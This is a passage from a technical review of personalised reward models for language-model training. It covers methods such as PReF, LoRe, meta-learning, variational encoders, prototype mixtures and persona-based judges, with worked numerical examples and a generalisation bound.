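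Shenfeld and colleagues first arrange the training data in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses, using a 1 or 0 to record each choice. Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, then finds the small set of patterns that best reproduces the table. This gives a first guess at each rater's weights and each pair's feature differences. They train the network to reproduce those differences, then refine the features and weights together using the ordinary loss.

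They also penalise large weights. Without a penalty, the scale is arbitrary, because multiplying every feature by 10 and dividing every weight by 10 leaves all predictions unchanged. In their experiments, either the features or the weights tended to become very large, which hurt performance. They trained each version ten times with different random seeds. Removing either the special start or the penalty made the results vary more between runs, and removing the special start had an especially large effect for new users.

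More generally, the model can mix its features in any reversible way and adjust the weights to compensate, so an individual feature needn't correspond to anything a person would recognise. To interpret their features, Shenfeld and colleagues looked for the main directions in which responses varied and asked GPT-4 to describe the responses at each extreme. Its labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which closely resembled the traits the researchers had used to create their simulated users.

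The table of raters and pairs is useful only if several people have judged the same pairs. PRISM has no such overlap because its participants wrote their own prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues write that the learning problem is ill-posed without overlap, so they had a language model play 50 different participants for each pair. Bose and colleagues were still able to train LoRe on PRISM's original ratings because LoRe computes its features from the text, so two raters who judged different responses can still provide evidence about the same feature. The weighted sum doesn't strictly require overlap, but overlap makes it easier to separate differences between raters from differences between the responses they saw.

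Bose and colleagues also average the loss within each rater before summing across raters. Someone with five comparisons then counts as much as someone with 500, which prevents the most active raters from dominating the features.

The three methods differ in several other respects:

| | Reward-feature model | LoRe | PReF |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Limits on a user's weights | None | Zero or above, adding up to 1 | Penalty on large weights |
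| Network that computes the features | Language model with 2 billion parameters, all trained | New last layer on a frozen reward model | Language model with 0.5 billion parameters and a new last layer |
| Special start for training | No | No | Yes, from the table of raters and pairs |
| Adaptation examples | Random | Random, or all that the user supplied | Pairs about which the model is most uncertain |

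LoRe takes by far the least compute to train. Its frozen reward model represents each response as 4,096 numbers, so a version with five features learns only 5 × 4,096 = 20,480 shared parameters and five weights per rater. However, LoRe can only use information that the frozen model already extracts from the text.

A model with too few features can't represent the ways raters differ, but Barreto and colleagues warn that one with too many may turn into a collection of reward models, one for each rater, whose features are of no use to anyone else. Bose and colleagues choose the number of features by trying several values between 2 and 50 and checking accuracy on held-out data.

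### Fitting the weights of a new user

With the features frozen, logistic regression can fit a new user's weights. This method predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum. Here the outcome is whether the user prefers A, and the inputs are the feature differences.

This problem is convex, unlike joint training. A loss is convex if, between any two settings of the weights, it never rises above the straight line joining its values at those settings. The loss in the earlier example of a trap was not convex, since it was 0.02 at both ends and 0.69 in the middle. A convex loss has no such traps, because if no small change to the weights reduces it, no large change does either.

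Convexity is particularly useful when data are few. In a convex problem, any sensible algorithm that runs for long enough reaches the lowest loss, wherever it starts. Without convexity, the result could depend on a random start, and two people who made identical choices could end up with different reward models. With thousands of comparisons, a developer could train from several starting points and keep the version that best predicted held-out comparisons, but a new user with only ten can't spare enough of them for a reliable check. Fitting also takes so little computation that Barreto and colleagues suggest doing it locally, with the heavier training of the features done centrally.

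They tried a more flexible alternative, in which adaptation also had to learn a small neural network with three hidden layers. With 10 examples per user, it predicted only 55.4% of choices, compared with 70.5% for the weighted sum. They suggest it had too many parameters for so little data. But its accuracy rose only to 57.1% with 100 examples, so a shortage of data may not be the whole explanation.

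Because the fitting problem is convex, the procedure finds the weights that best fit the comparisons. Those weights may still describe the person poorly, since a few choices are compatible with many different preferences.

### A worked example

Suppose the two features are brevity and formality, and a new user makes three comparisons. Each difference below is the chosen response's feature value minus the rejected response's.

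| Comparison | Brevity | Formality | What the user chose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | The shorter of two equally formal responses |
| 2 | 0 | −1 | The less formal of two equally short responses |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | A response that was both shorter and less formal |

One step of gradient descent changes the weights by

step size × the sum, over the comparisons, of (1 − predicted probability of the actual choice) × Δ

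A comparison that the model already predicts confidently has little effect, and one that it gets wrong has a large effect. If the weights start at zero, the model gives every choice a probability of 50%, so each comparison contributes half of its differences. With a step size of 1, the new weights are

w = 0.5 × [(1, 0) + (0, −1) + (1, −1)] = (1, −1)

The weights fitted from three comparisons are (1, −1), which suggests that this person likes brevity and dislikes formality. In a new pair, A is slightly shorter than B but considerably more formal, with a difference of (0.5, 1). The adapted gap is 1 × 0.5 + (−1) × 1 = −0.5, so the model predicts a 38% chance that the user prefers A. A fixed model with weights of (0.5, 0.5) for everyone would have a gap of 0.75 and predict 68%, so it would rank A higher for this person, whereas the adapted model ranks B higher.

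### Why the weights need a limit

The weights (1, −1) rank all three pairs correctly, but they don't minimise the loss. Each doubling of the weights widens the score gap in every pair, which makes the recorded choices more probable and lowers the loss. The total loss over the three comparisons is 0.75 with weights of (1, −1), 0.01 with (5, −5) and 0.0001 with (10, −10). It approaches zero but never reaches it, so there are no best weights, and an algorithm that ran for ever would increase them without limit.

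Meanwhile, the prediction for the new pair falls from 38% to 8% and then to less than 1%. Three choices are too few to justify that much confidence. Multiplying all the weights by the same factor above 1 leaves pairwise accuracy unchanged, but in reinforcement learning it pushes the language model harder towards one response.

This problem arises whenever some set of weights ranks all of a user's adaptation examples correctly. That is common when there are few examples and many features, even if the user chose at random. The usual remedy is regularisation, which discourages extreme weights. In adaptation as in training, Shenfeld and colleagues add a penalty on the squared weights:

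penalty = (λ/2) × (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K²)

In the example, λ = 1 gives weights of about (0.59, −0.59) and a prediction of 43% for the new pair. With λ = 0.1, the weights are about (1.76, −1.76) and the prediction is 29%. Each new comparison adds to the loss while the penalty stays the same, so the person's own choices gradually have more influence on the weights. The penalty also ensures that exactly one set of weights is best.

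LoRe's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so they can't grow without limit. But ruling out negative weights causes a problem in this example. If the features are brevity and formality, the best permitted weights are (1, 0). The model learns that the user likes short responses but can't represent a dislike of formality, and it gives A a 62% chance in the new pair. To do better, LoRe would need a third feature, learned in training, that rewards informality. The best weights would then be half on brevity and half on informality, and A's chance would fall to 44%. So LoRe may need two features where the other methods need one. Barreto and colleagues describe the restriction as slight.

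In their own experiments, they adapted the model with a fixed number of small gradient steps, about 384 per user. Stopping early also limits how far the weights can move from their starting point, as taking a single step did in the worked example.

### Learning where to start

If adaptation takes only a few steps, the result depends heavily on the starting point. Zero is an odd starting point because it amounts to assuming that a new user doesn't care about anything. Suppose the model has a third feature, accuracy, and the two responses in each of the three comparisons were equally accurate. The comparisons then contain no information about how much this person values accuracy, so gradient descent from zero leaves that weight at zero, even if every training rater preferred accurate responses. A penalty that pulls weights towards zero has the same effect.

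Meta Reward Modeling, the method in *One Adapts to Any*, learns the starting weights from the training raters. It applies a general technique called model-agnostic meta-learning, which trains a model to be easy to adapt. The procedure treats each training rater as if they were new, and splits their comparisons into a small support set and a larger query set, with 10% in the former and 90% in the latter. It then alternates between two loops:

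- The inner loop imitates adaptation. It begins with the shared starting weights w₀ and takes one gradient step on a rater's support set, which produces personal weights for that rater.
- The outer loop tests those personal weights on the rater's query set. It then changes w₀ and the features so that the same small step would have worked better.

In symbols, the inner loop computes

w_u = w₀ − α × (gradient of the loss on u's support set, at w₀)

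where α is the step size. The outer loop adjusts w₀ and the features to reduce the loss of w_u on the query set, with extra emphasis on raters whom the model predicts badly. To do this, it has to work out how a change in w₀ would alter the result of the inner step, which makes training more expensive.

On Reddit TL;DR, Meta Reward Modeling has 100 training comparisons per rater. The inner loop fits the rater's weights to 10 of them, and the outer loop computes the query loss on the other 90. Features that lead to poor estimates from small samples raise the query loss, so the outer loop changes them. Ordinary joint training fits each rater's weights to all of that rater's training data at once, so it does not favor features whose weights can be estimated from a small sample.

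The worked example shows how much the starting weights can matter. If adaptation begins at the fixed model's weights of (0.5, 0.5) instead of zero, the same step on the same three comparisons gives weights of about (1.38, −0.62). The prediction for the new pair is then 52%, between the 38% reached from zero and the 68% that the fixed model predicts for everyone. Starting from the fixed model helps a typical user because it guards against reading too much into three choices. A user whose preferences are far from typical needs more comparisons, or larger steps, to overcome those starting weights. The starting weights learned in the outer loop also reflect whoever was in the training data, though they aren't simply the average rater's weights.

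To find out which parts of the method matter, *One Adapts to Any* removed them one at a time and measured the average accuracy for new PRISM users over 20 random splits:

| Version | Accuracy for new users |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 64.9% |
| Without extra emphasis on hard-to-predict raters | 64.5% |
| One adaptable neural network instead of a weighted sum | 63.8% |
| Without meta-learning | 63.1% |

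Removing meta-learning lowered the score the most, to 63.1%. That version trains each user's weights separately, much as LoRe does, and LoRe also scored 63.1% in the same set of experiments. This supports the idea that the gain comes from the starting point and the practice at adapting. However, the largest difference is only 1.8 percentage points, and the spread between random splits was 0.4 to 0.8 points.

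It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from personalisation. With a single feature, a user's weight can only scale the shared scores or reverse their ranking. Yet adding a second feature improved accuracy only slightly, and adding more made no noticeable difference. Adaptation on PRISM was also a single step with a learning rate of 0.001, which may leave users close to the shared starting weights. Part of the gain could therefore come from finding better weights for everyone.

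### Allowing for uncertainty about the user

All the methods so far give each person a single set of weights, whether the person made three comparisons or 300. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* that a reward model should also represent uncertainty about a user. Their method, variational reward factorization, keeps the weighted sum but replaces the logistic regression with a neural network that takes the user's comparisons as input.

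This network, the encoder, converts each comparison into a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) in an abstract space of preferences. The centre of the curve is the network's guess about where the user belongs, and its variance shows how vague the guess is. The method then combines the guesses, giving more weight to the precise ones:

centre = (sum of centreᵢ / varianceᵢ) / (sum of 1 / varianceᵢ)

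variance = 1 / (sum of 1 / varianceᵢ)

For example, if one comparison gives an estimated position of 1 with a variance of 1, and another gives 3 with a variance of 4, the combined estimate is 1.4, closer to the more precise of the two. Its variance is 0.8, lower than either original. In an example from PRISM, two users both made consistent choices, but the method was less certain about the user with three comparisons than the one with 19.

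The same space contains one bell curve for each reward feature, which represents the type of user who cares about that feature. The method measures the distance between the user and each of these curves, taking both centres and spreads into account, and gives nearer features larger weights:

w_k = e^(−distance_k / τ) / (the sum of the same expression over all features)

The constant τ controls how strongly the nearest features dominate. As in LoRe, the weights are never negative and add up to 1.

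The loss also accounts for uncertainty. Suppose a user's weights on two features are equal, and the chosen response scores 3 higher on one and 1 lower on the other. The average gap is 1, which would normally mean a 73% chance of that choice. But the two gaps have a variance of 4, so the method divides the average gap by √(1 + π × variance / 8), or about 1.6, and predicts 65% instead. If the chosen response had scored 1 higher on both features, the variance would be zero and the prediction would stay at 73%.

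This division shrinks the gap without changing its sign, so it doesn't directly change which response scores higher. It can still affect accuracy because ambiguous comparisons have less influence on what the model learns. When Lee and colleagues went back to the ordinary loss, accuracy for new users fell by 2.6 percentage points on PersonalLLM, 1.6 on Reddit TL;DR and 3.5 on PRISM.

The method's estimate of its uncertainty about a person's position shrinks even when the comparisons contradict each other. The encoder processes each comparison separately, and the formula for the combined variance doesn't depend on whether the resulting guesses agree. Two comparisons that each have a variance of 1 give a combined variance of 0.5, even if they place the user at opposite ends of the space. The conflict may still affect the weights, because a user placed between several features gets some weight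 on each, and the loss then discounts comparisons on which those features disagree.

Once the language model had processed the text, an encoder took 0.6 milliseconds to work out a new user's weights from their comparisons, while methods that run gradient descent for each user took 83 to 114 milliseconds. No individual would notice the difference, but for a million users it comes to about 10 minutes instead of 23 to 32 hours.

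The encoder doesn't check the weights it produces for a new user against the choices that user actually made. Logistic regression searches for weights that reproduce those choices, whereas the encoder applies a rule it learned from the training raters. If that rule works badly for an unusual person, no further fitting corrects it. Training also encourages the encoder to place users near the shared features' curves. This improved average accuracy, but it could reduce accuracy for people who don't resemble any of the learned types. Lee and colleagues didn't compare their method with Meta Reward Modeling, which also uses other people's data to make up for a shortage of examples, so it isn't clear which works better.

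### Adaptation can only reweight what the model has learned

All five methods freeze the features, so if two responses have the same value on every feature, the model predicts a 50% chance that the user prefers either one, whatever the user's weights are. If no feature distinguishes religious responses from secular ones, the grieving person from the previous section can't train the model to score religious answers higher, however many comparisons they make.

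The model might even learn the wrong preference. Suppose this person chooses the religious response three times, and each time it happens to be longer than the secular one, with a difference of −1 on brevity and 0 on formality. One step from zero gives weights of (−1.5, 0), which represent a preference for long answers. If the religious response in the next pair is shorter by 1, the model gives it only an 18% chance of being preferred. The model ranks all three adaptation examples correctly, so the error becomes visible only in a pair where the religious response isn't longer.

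A feature can also be missing because each training rater valued two properties equally. If every rater liked caution as much as politeness, the model could fit all their choices with one feature that combined the two. It could not then use that feature to represent a new user who wanted polite but bold answers. So what the model can learn about a new person depends on how the training raters differed, as well as on what they liked.

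Requiring non-negative weights makes this limit stricter. In LoRe and variational reward factorization, a user's reward is a weighted average of the features. If every feature scores A above B, every weighted average does too, so the model can never predict that someone prefers B. The reward-feature model, PReF and Meta Reward Modeling allow negative weights, so they can represent a person who dislikes something that all the training raters liked, if a feature measures it. For people with unusual preferences, this difference could matter more than its small effect on average accuracy suggests.

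When Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on volunteers from Harvard and MIT, some chose the personalised response almost every time, while others were close to indifferent. Missing features may explain the difference. PReF had learned its features from simulated users who differed in seven traits, such as humour and politeness. The researchers suggest that for some people, none of these features offered a way to improve on the standard response.

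Developers can add features by hand, and Barreto and colleagues mention safety and factuality as examples. The weighted sum makes this easy because each new feature needs only one more weight per user. But a developer has to know in advance that a property matters to someone and have a way to measure it.

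## What other ways are there to adapt to a person or a group?

Instead of a list of weights on shared features, a method can represent a user with a vector that a neural network computes, a mixture of earlier users, a set of examples that a transformer takes as input, or a written description. With most of these, as with reward features, the model can represent a new user's tastes only if the training raters' choices revealed similar ones. Written descriptions are the exception, but they have other problems.

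### Encoders that turn comparisons into a vector

Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, compute a latent vector, z, from a few of a person's comparisons. "Latent" means that nobody says in advance what the numbers in the vector stand for. The calculation has four steps:

1. A pre-trained language model converts each prompt and response into a list of numbers.
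2. A second network, the encoder, processes each comparison and then combines the results. It can give some comparisons more influence than others.
3. The encoder outputs a bell curve for z, like the one that represents a user in variational reward factorization.
4. A third network takes a value of z from this curve, together with a new prompt and response, and outputs a reward.

Training adjusts the encoder and the reward network together to minimise

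loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen, z) − r(x, rejected, z)) + D(user's curve, standard curve)

where D measures how far the user's curve has moved from a standard curve that is the same for everyone. This second term has a similar effect to the penalty on large weights, because it keeps the estimate near a common starting point unless the comparisons justify moving it. With larger datasets, Poddar and colleagues also had to show the model each training comparison four or eight times, each time with a different selection of the same user's other choices.

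Variational reward factorization uses the curve to set weights on shared features. Here, by contrast, z goes straight into the reward network, so it can change the scores in any way the network has learned. This causes a practical problem because the scale of the scores can differ between users. Suppose the model scores three responses 1, 0 and −1 for one user and 10, 0 and −10 for another. Both users rank the responses identically, but if a developer trains one language model to serve them both, the second user's rewards have far more influence.

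Poddar and colleagues therefore replace each reward with the average probability that the response would beat the others, which amounts to a Borda count for a single user. In the example, this shrinks the gap between the best and worst responses from 2 to 0.61 for the first user and from 20 to 1.00 for the second.

A simpler encoder comes from Kobalczyk, Fanconi and colleagues (2024), in *Few-shot Steerable Alignment*. They adapt neural processes, a type of model that learns to make predictions from small sets of examples:

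z = h₂(average of h₁(chosen, rejected) over the user's comparisons)

Both h₁ and h₂ are neural networks. Because the formula takes an average, it works with any number of comparisons in any order. In training, the model receives between zero and ten of a user's comparisons and predicts 20 others. Training with zero comparisons gives it a default for people who haven't supplied any. In the version the researchers present, z is a single vector with no spread. Two comparisons and 200 comparisons with the same average produce the same z, so the model can't account for the greater uncertainty about a user who supplied only two.

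The same researchers also apply the idea directly to a language model. A network converts the user's comparisons into multipliers for the language model's parameters, which changes what the model writes without a separate reward model.

### When comparisons reveal nothing about the user

An encoder can only distinguish two kinds of user if they make different choices. Kobalczyk and colleagues work this out for two equally large groups, one of which always picks the more helpful response and the other the more honest one. After a single comparison, the best possible guess about which group a user belongs to is wrong with probability

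error = 1/4 + arcsin(ρ) / 2π

where ρ is the correlation between helpfulness and honesty across responses. If ρ is −1, the more helpful response is always the less honest one, so one choice settles the matter and the error is zero. If ρ is 0, the error is 25%. If ρ is 0.7, it is 37%, because the two groups would make the same choice in about three-quarters of pairs. If ρ is 1, they always agree and the guess is no better than a coin toss.

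More comparisons help, but slowly when both groups would answer most of them the same way. With ρ at 0.7, there is a 24% chance (0.75⁵) that the groups would agree on all five of a new user's comparisons. If 90% of people belong to the larger group, the best guess in that case is that the new user does too. Guessing this way misclassifies 24% of the smaller group and nobody in the larger one. Real people are also inconsistent, which makes members of the smaller group even harder to identify.

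Uninformative pairs also make training less effective. Kobalczyk and colleagues trained three models on simulated users who valued either helpfulness or honesty. The two types of user disagreed on 50% of the first model's training pairs, 75% of the second's and 100% of the third's. The first model did significantly worse than the other two.

One remedy is to ask the comparison questions that would reduce uncertainty about z the most. Variational preference learning can estimate which ones would do so from the spread of its bell curve. In simulated control tasks, Poddar and colleagues found that half as many questions chosen this way performed as well as randomly chosen ones. But informative questions were easier to find in their main language-model tests than in ordinary use, because they had removed pairs on which all the simulated users agreed.

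The method still beat a fixed reward model when 25% of the users' answers were reversed at random to imitate mistakes. At 50%, the answers contain no information, and the method did about as well as the fixed model. Falling back to that level is sensible for the average user, but it leaves someone in a minority with a reward model that reflects the majority's preferences.

### Mixtures of prototype users

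Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, describe each person as a blend of a few prototype users. One version of their method uses the ideal point model from psychology, which assumes that people prefer whichever option is closer to their ideal:

P(A preferred to B) = h(distance²(B, ideal) − distance²(A, ideal))

Here h is an increasing function such as the logistic function. With K prototypes p₁ to p_K, the user's ideal is

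ideal = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w_Kp_K

where the weights are never negative and add up to 1. Training uses everyone's comparisons to learn the prototypes and a way of placing responses in the same space. For a new user, the procedure fits only the K weights.

Suppose the space has one dimension, length, and the prototypes are at 0 (very short) and 10 (very long). Someone with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 has an ideal length of 3. If responses A and B have lengths of 2 and 6, their squared distances from the ideal are 1 and 9, so the model predicts that this person prefers A. An ideal point can represent a taste for medium-length answers, which a weight on a simple brevity feature can't do because it would make shorter answers always better or always worse.

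In the other version of PAL, the ideal depends on the prompt, and the reward is a weighted average of K shared scores. This makes it very similar to LoRe, with each prototype acting as a feature.

Blending also limits who the model can represent. If someone's ideal length is 14, the closest blend has an ideal of 10. Given responses of length 9 and 12, the model predicts that they prefer 9, although 12 is nearer to their real ideal. More comparisons don't help, because no permitted weights can produce an ideal above 10. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method won't generalise to people outside the range of the prototypes, and suggest learning new prototypes as such users arrive.

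With fewer prototypes, there is less to learn about each person. For a simplified version of the method, Chen and colleagues proved that the number of comparisons needed from a new user grows roughly in proportion to K, the number of prototypes, if there are enough training raters to learn the shared parts well. In earlier theory for known users, without prototypes, the number of comparisons needed grew with the number of values representing each response, which can be in the thousands.

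But a small K misses some of the ways people differ, and a larger K needs more data. In a 2024 preprint of the same work, Chen, Rege and colleagues found that several prototypes could do worse than one if each simulated training rater had supplied too few comparisons. With the real Reddit TL;DR raters, they found that models with one, five and ten prototypes were almost equally accurate, even for raters in the training data. They suggest that datasets collected under strict instructions contain little diversity to learn, which fits with these raters having been trained to agree with the researchers who collected the data.

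### Mixtures of actual users

A model can also represent a new user as a mixture of earlier users instead of prototypes. Peng, Bigham and Wu (2026) did this for app screens designed by language models in *Efficient Personalization of Generative User Interfaces*. They had 20 people judge the same 600 pairs of screens. Two people chosen at random agreed on only 62% of pairs.

A new user begins with equal weights on all the earlier users. After each answer, Bayes' rule updates the weights:

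new weight of user d = old weight of d × P(d would give this answer) / total for all users

Suppose there are three earlier users and the new user prefers screen A to screen B:

| Earlier user | Old weight | Chance of choosing A | Old weight × chance | New weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 33.3% | 80% | 26.7% | 53.3% |
| Ben | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| Carla | 33.3% | 20% | 6.7% | 13.3% |

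The products add up to 50%, so dividing each by 50% gives the new weights. Suppose Ana preferred the first screen in another pair, while Ben and Carla preferred the second. If a vote for the first screen counts as +1 and a vote for the second as −1, equal weights give an average of −0.33, so the prediction is the second screen. The new weights give 0.53 − 0.33 − 0.13 = +0.07, so a single answer has reversed the prediction.

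The study's version has four possible answers, because users also say whether one screen is much better than the other. To evaluate a new pair, the model finds the 100 most visually similar pairs in the data and averages earlier users' answers to them, giving more weight to more similar pairs and to people who resemble the new user. It also chooses each question to reveal as much as possible about whom the new user resembles.

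Peng and colleagues tested this by treating each of the 20 participants in turn as the new user. Learning the weights from eight comparisons improved accuracy by only 0.93 percentage points over equal weights, from 61.1% to 62.1%. Most of the method's accuracy therefore came from what the earlier users had in common. When the new user has given few answers, the weights can remain spread over many earlier users, and the prediction stays close to their average opinion. As with LoRe's features, no set of weights can reverse a preference that all the earlier users shared.

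### A transformer that takes a group's examples as input

*Group Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Dang and Grover, 2023) adds a separate transformer, the type of neural network behind modern language models, to an existing language model. The transformer takes in some prompts and responses with scores for how much a group likes them, followed by new prompts and responses without scores, and predicts the missing scores. The method doesn't need a vector or weights for each new group.

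To train it, the researchers repeatedly picked a group, split its data at random into examples and blanks, and adjusted the transformer to fill in the blanks more accurately. Training on many groups teaches it how preferences on some questions predict preferences on others. For a new group, its parameters stay the same and only the examples in its input change. The researchers removed the part of the transformer that records input order, since the order of a group's examples carries no information. They also made the prediction for each blank independent of the other blanks. A developer can use the predicted scores as rewards, for instance in best-of-n.

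Their main experiments used opinion surveys instead of comparisons between chatbot responses. One experiment covered 22 US demographic groups, defined by characteristics such as income, ideology, race and sex, and used 500 of the poll questions that Santurkar and colleagues compiled. The other covered 14 countries and 2,554 questions on topics such as politics, technology and religion. The transformer had to predict the share of a group that gave each answer, and was scored on how closely its predictions matched the real shares.

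Zhao and colleagues trained Group Preference Optimization on some groups and tested it on others. They compared it with several alternatives, including describing the group in a prompt, putting examples of the group's answers in the prompt, and fine-tuning a separate model for each group. On average, Group Preference Optimization beat the best alternative by 7.1% for the US groups and 8.4% for the countries. They report that it also adapted best to individuals.

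This is good evidence that groups' opinions follow patterns that a model can learn from other groups. But each example in the group experiments averaged many people's answers, so even a handful contained a lot of data and was much less noisy than one person's choices.

With few examples, the transformer relies heavily on how closely a new group resembles its training groups. If a new country answers the first five questions much as those groups did, the transformer will probably predict a similar answer to the sixth. The examples therefore need to include questions on which the new group is unusual, and these may be hard to identify in advance.

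### Describing the user in words

The simplest text-based method is to put a user's past comparisons into a language model's prompt and ask which of two new responses the user would prefer. This method has no user-specific parameters to fit, but the model has to infer what the user's choices have in common, and long examples take up a lot of space in the prompt.

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) uses a language model to suggest reasons for the user's choices, then to write a persona, a short description of the user, from those reasons. The method also selects the most informative past comparisons and combines them with the persona in a prompt. It checks this process against the user's recorded choices, since a good explanation should help predict them. The prompt can go to a language model acting as a judge or to a reward model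 trained to use such prompts.

Users can read a persona and, in principle, correct it, unlike a latent vector. A persona can also describe preferences that none of the training raters had. A language model can already distinguish religious from secular consolation, so it can write that the grieving person from earlier sections prefers religious consolation, even if the training raters' choices never depended on religion.

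It can also write something false. If the religious responses are also longer, as in the previous section's example, "likes thorough answers" explains the choices as well as "wants religious comfort" does. Checking the explanations against those choices can't show which is right, but here the person can see the mistake.

Asking users to describe what they like doesn't fully solve this. Peng and colleagues had 12 new users describe what they liked in an interface and make eight comparisons. For each request, a language model used the written description to produce 16 designs. The researchers picked one design with their mixture method and another with a language-model judge that saw the description. In comparisons that also included two simpler approaches, users chose the mixture method's designs 60% of the time and the judge's 51%. Some people who had asked for minimal designs preferred denser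 ones when the extra information made browsing easier.

### Writing new criteria for each request

A fixed persona may not reflect how a person's preferences change with the situation. *P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who wants brief answers while driving and more expressive ones in casual conversation. Its reward model takes the current prompt, the candidate responses, three of the user's past comparisons and any preferences the user has stated. It then writes an "evaluation chain" made up of a persona suited to the situation, a list of weighted criteria and a score for each response.

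For one PRISM participant who asked for music recommendations, an evaluation chain gave 30 of 100 points to helpfulness and 10 to creativity. When the same person asked whether people are responsible for their immoral actions, the criteria no longer included creativity, and openness to philosophical discussion received 15 points.

Training has three stages:

- The model first learns to imitate evaluation chains written by a stronger language model, after the researchers have filtered out poor ones.
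- Reinforcement learning then rewards it for giving the chosen response a higher score, and for writing criteria that cover what the user is known to want. A language-model judge assesses the second part.
- Finally, the model practises on a growing proportion of difficult comparisons, with a reward only for scoring the right response higher.

In the second stage, rewarding only the criteria or only the final choice worked less well than rewarding both.

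P-GenRM can also draw on other users. The researchers convert written preference analyses into vectors, group them into 50 clusters and adjust the centre of each cluster, called a user prototype, to help predict its members' choices. For a new request, the model writes several evaluation chains for the user and several based on similar people from the nearest cluster, then adds the average scores from the two sets. Writing several chains reduces the effect of one bad guess about what the user wants.

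The model does much worse with one or two past comparisons than with three, and adding a fourth doesn't clearly help. Zhang, Lin and colleagues reason that a single choice could be a one-off and that two are too few to show a pattern. They acknowledge that writing a chain can be slower than producing a score directly.

### Adapting to a person or to a group

Pooling people into groups provides more data, but it assumes that the members want similar things. Suppose 20 people each make five comparisons between a short and a long answer, and together they choose the short one about 60% of the time. For a typical member, whose own rate is also 60%, an estimate from their five choices would have a standard error of 22 percentage points, compared with about 5 points for an estimate from the group's 100 choices. The group estimate would therefore be much more accurate for that member.

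The people who differ most from their group lose the most from pooling. Suppose a member chooses the short answer 90% of the time. An estimate from this person's own choices has a standard error of 13 percentage points, while the group's estimate is wrong by about 30. More data from the rest of the group would make the group's estimate more precise, but no more accurate for this person.

Even large differences between groups may be of little help in predicting individuals' preferences. If 60% of one group and 40% of another equally large group prefer A to B, a model given these exact shares and a person's group can predict that person's choice only 60% of the time, compared with 50% without the group. A method that predicts group averages well, such as Group Preference Optimization, may therefore still predict individual members' choices poorly.

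Zhang, Lin and colleagues measured how much demographics helped on a filtered version of PRISM, chosen to contain comparisons on which personalisation could make a difference. They gave two sizes of Llama, a family of models from Meta, different information about the user and asked which response that person had preferred:

| Information about the user | Accuracy, smaller model | Accuracy, larger model |
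| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 52.6% | 54.1% |
| Demographics | 53.0% | 54.2% |
| Past choices | 56.2% | 57.1% |

Demographics added 0.4 points for the smaller model and 0.1 for the larger one, both within the margin of error. Past choices added 3.6 and 3.0 points, respectively.

In a smaller test with OpenAI's o3, a stronger model, demographic details including age, gender, education, religion, ethnicity and location raised accuracy from 62.4% to 63.3%. Users' own instructions for how an AI should respond raised it to 64.2%.

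These experiments give little support to the idea that a demographic profile can replace a person's own choices. The survey of 550 people discussed earlier also gives it little support, because demographic groups gave similar answers on average. However, the experiments measure only what a language model can do with demographics in a prompt, and a model trained on many people's demographics and choices might learn more from the demographics.

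Groups based on past choices should be more informative than demographic ones, because their members have already shown similar preferences. But they still aren't a good substitute for the person's own choices. P-GenRM's accuracy in scoring PRISM responses was 57.7% when it used only eight similar users and 65.3% when it used the person's own choices.

Combining the two sources worked better, reaching 68.1% accuracy with sixteen evaluation chains for the user and eight based on similar people. But 32 chains for the user alone reached 67.7%, so most of the improvement may have come from averaging more chains, and using similar users may mainly reduce the computation needed. Increasing the number of similar users from eight to sixteen lowered accuracy to 64.6%, worse than using none.

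Group information is most useful before a person has made any comparisons. PAL can start a new user at the average of the training raters, and Peng and colleagues' method starts with equal weights on earlier users. As the person makes comparisons, both methods move away from that starting point, but only towards people or prototypes already in the model.

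## Must the training raters include people like the new user?

Barreto and colleagues argue that a reward model can adapt to a person even if no training rater had the same combination of preferences. The learned features do have to cover everything the person cares about.

Suppose one training rater likes short, formal answers and another likes short, casual ones. A model can learn brevity and formality as two separate features from their choices. If a new user likes long, casual answers, weights of (−1, −1) on those features describe the user's preferences exactly, although neither rater had that combination of tastes.

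Another new user is learning English and wants simple vocabulary. The training raters were all fluent and paid no attention to vocabulary, so the model has no feature for it. Like the grieving person in earlier sections, this user can't make up for the missing feature by supplying more comparisons.

The simulations by Barreto and colleagues test new combinations of tastes. In the standard set-up, each of the 60 training raters had a 70% chance of liking each of the 13 properties that define a simulated user. At those rates, about 95% of new users have a combination of tastes that no rater had. But the chance that all 60 raters agreed about even one property is below one in 100 million. The experiments are therefore good evidence that a model can handle new combinations, but they don't test criteria missing from training.

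Other benchmarks have the same limitation. *Using Context Is Not Enough* takes two benchmarks from UltraFeedback, with two or four types of user. The same types appear in training and testing, and only the prompts are new. It also trains on 100 PersonalLLM users and tests on 20 others, but all 120 are mixtures of the same ten reward models.

### How the number of raters limits the error

A model can do well on its training raters and worse on everybody else. Barreto and colleagues derived a limit on that difference. They assume that a developer draws m raters at random from the population and collects n comparisons from each, and they rescale the loss to run from 0 to 1. With probability at least 1 − δ, a model's average loss on the training comparisons then differs from its average loss over the whole population by at most

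[g + √(g² + 18gm(W/n + B))] / 3m, where g = ln(2/δ)

The other terms are:

- W, the within-user variance, measures how much the loss varies between comparisons by the same person. A model might predict someone's choices well on recipes and badly on politics.
- B, the between-user variance, measures how much the average loss varies from person to person. It is large if the model serves some people much better than others.
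- δ is the probability that the limit fails. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and g is about 3.69.

More comparisons per rater shrink W/n but don't affect B, because they only add detail about the same people, so the bound levels off above zero as n grows. Only adding raters reduces the effect of B, and the bound then falls towards zero roughly in proportion to 1/√m.

The table divides 6,000 comparisons among different numbers of raters, assuming a within-user variance of 0.10 and a between-user variance of 0.05.

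| Raters (m) | Comparisons each (n) | W/n | B | Bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 100 | 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.102 |
| 600 | 10 | 0.010 | 0.05 | 0.029 |
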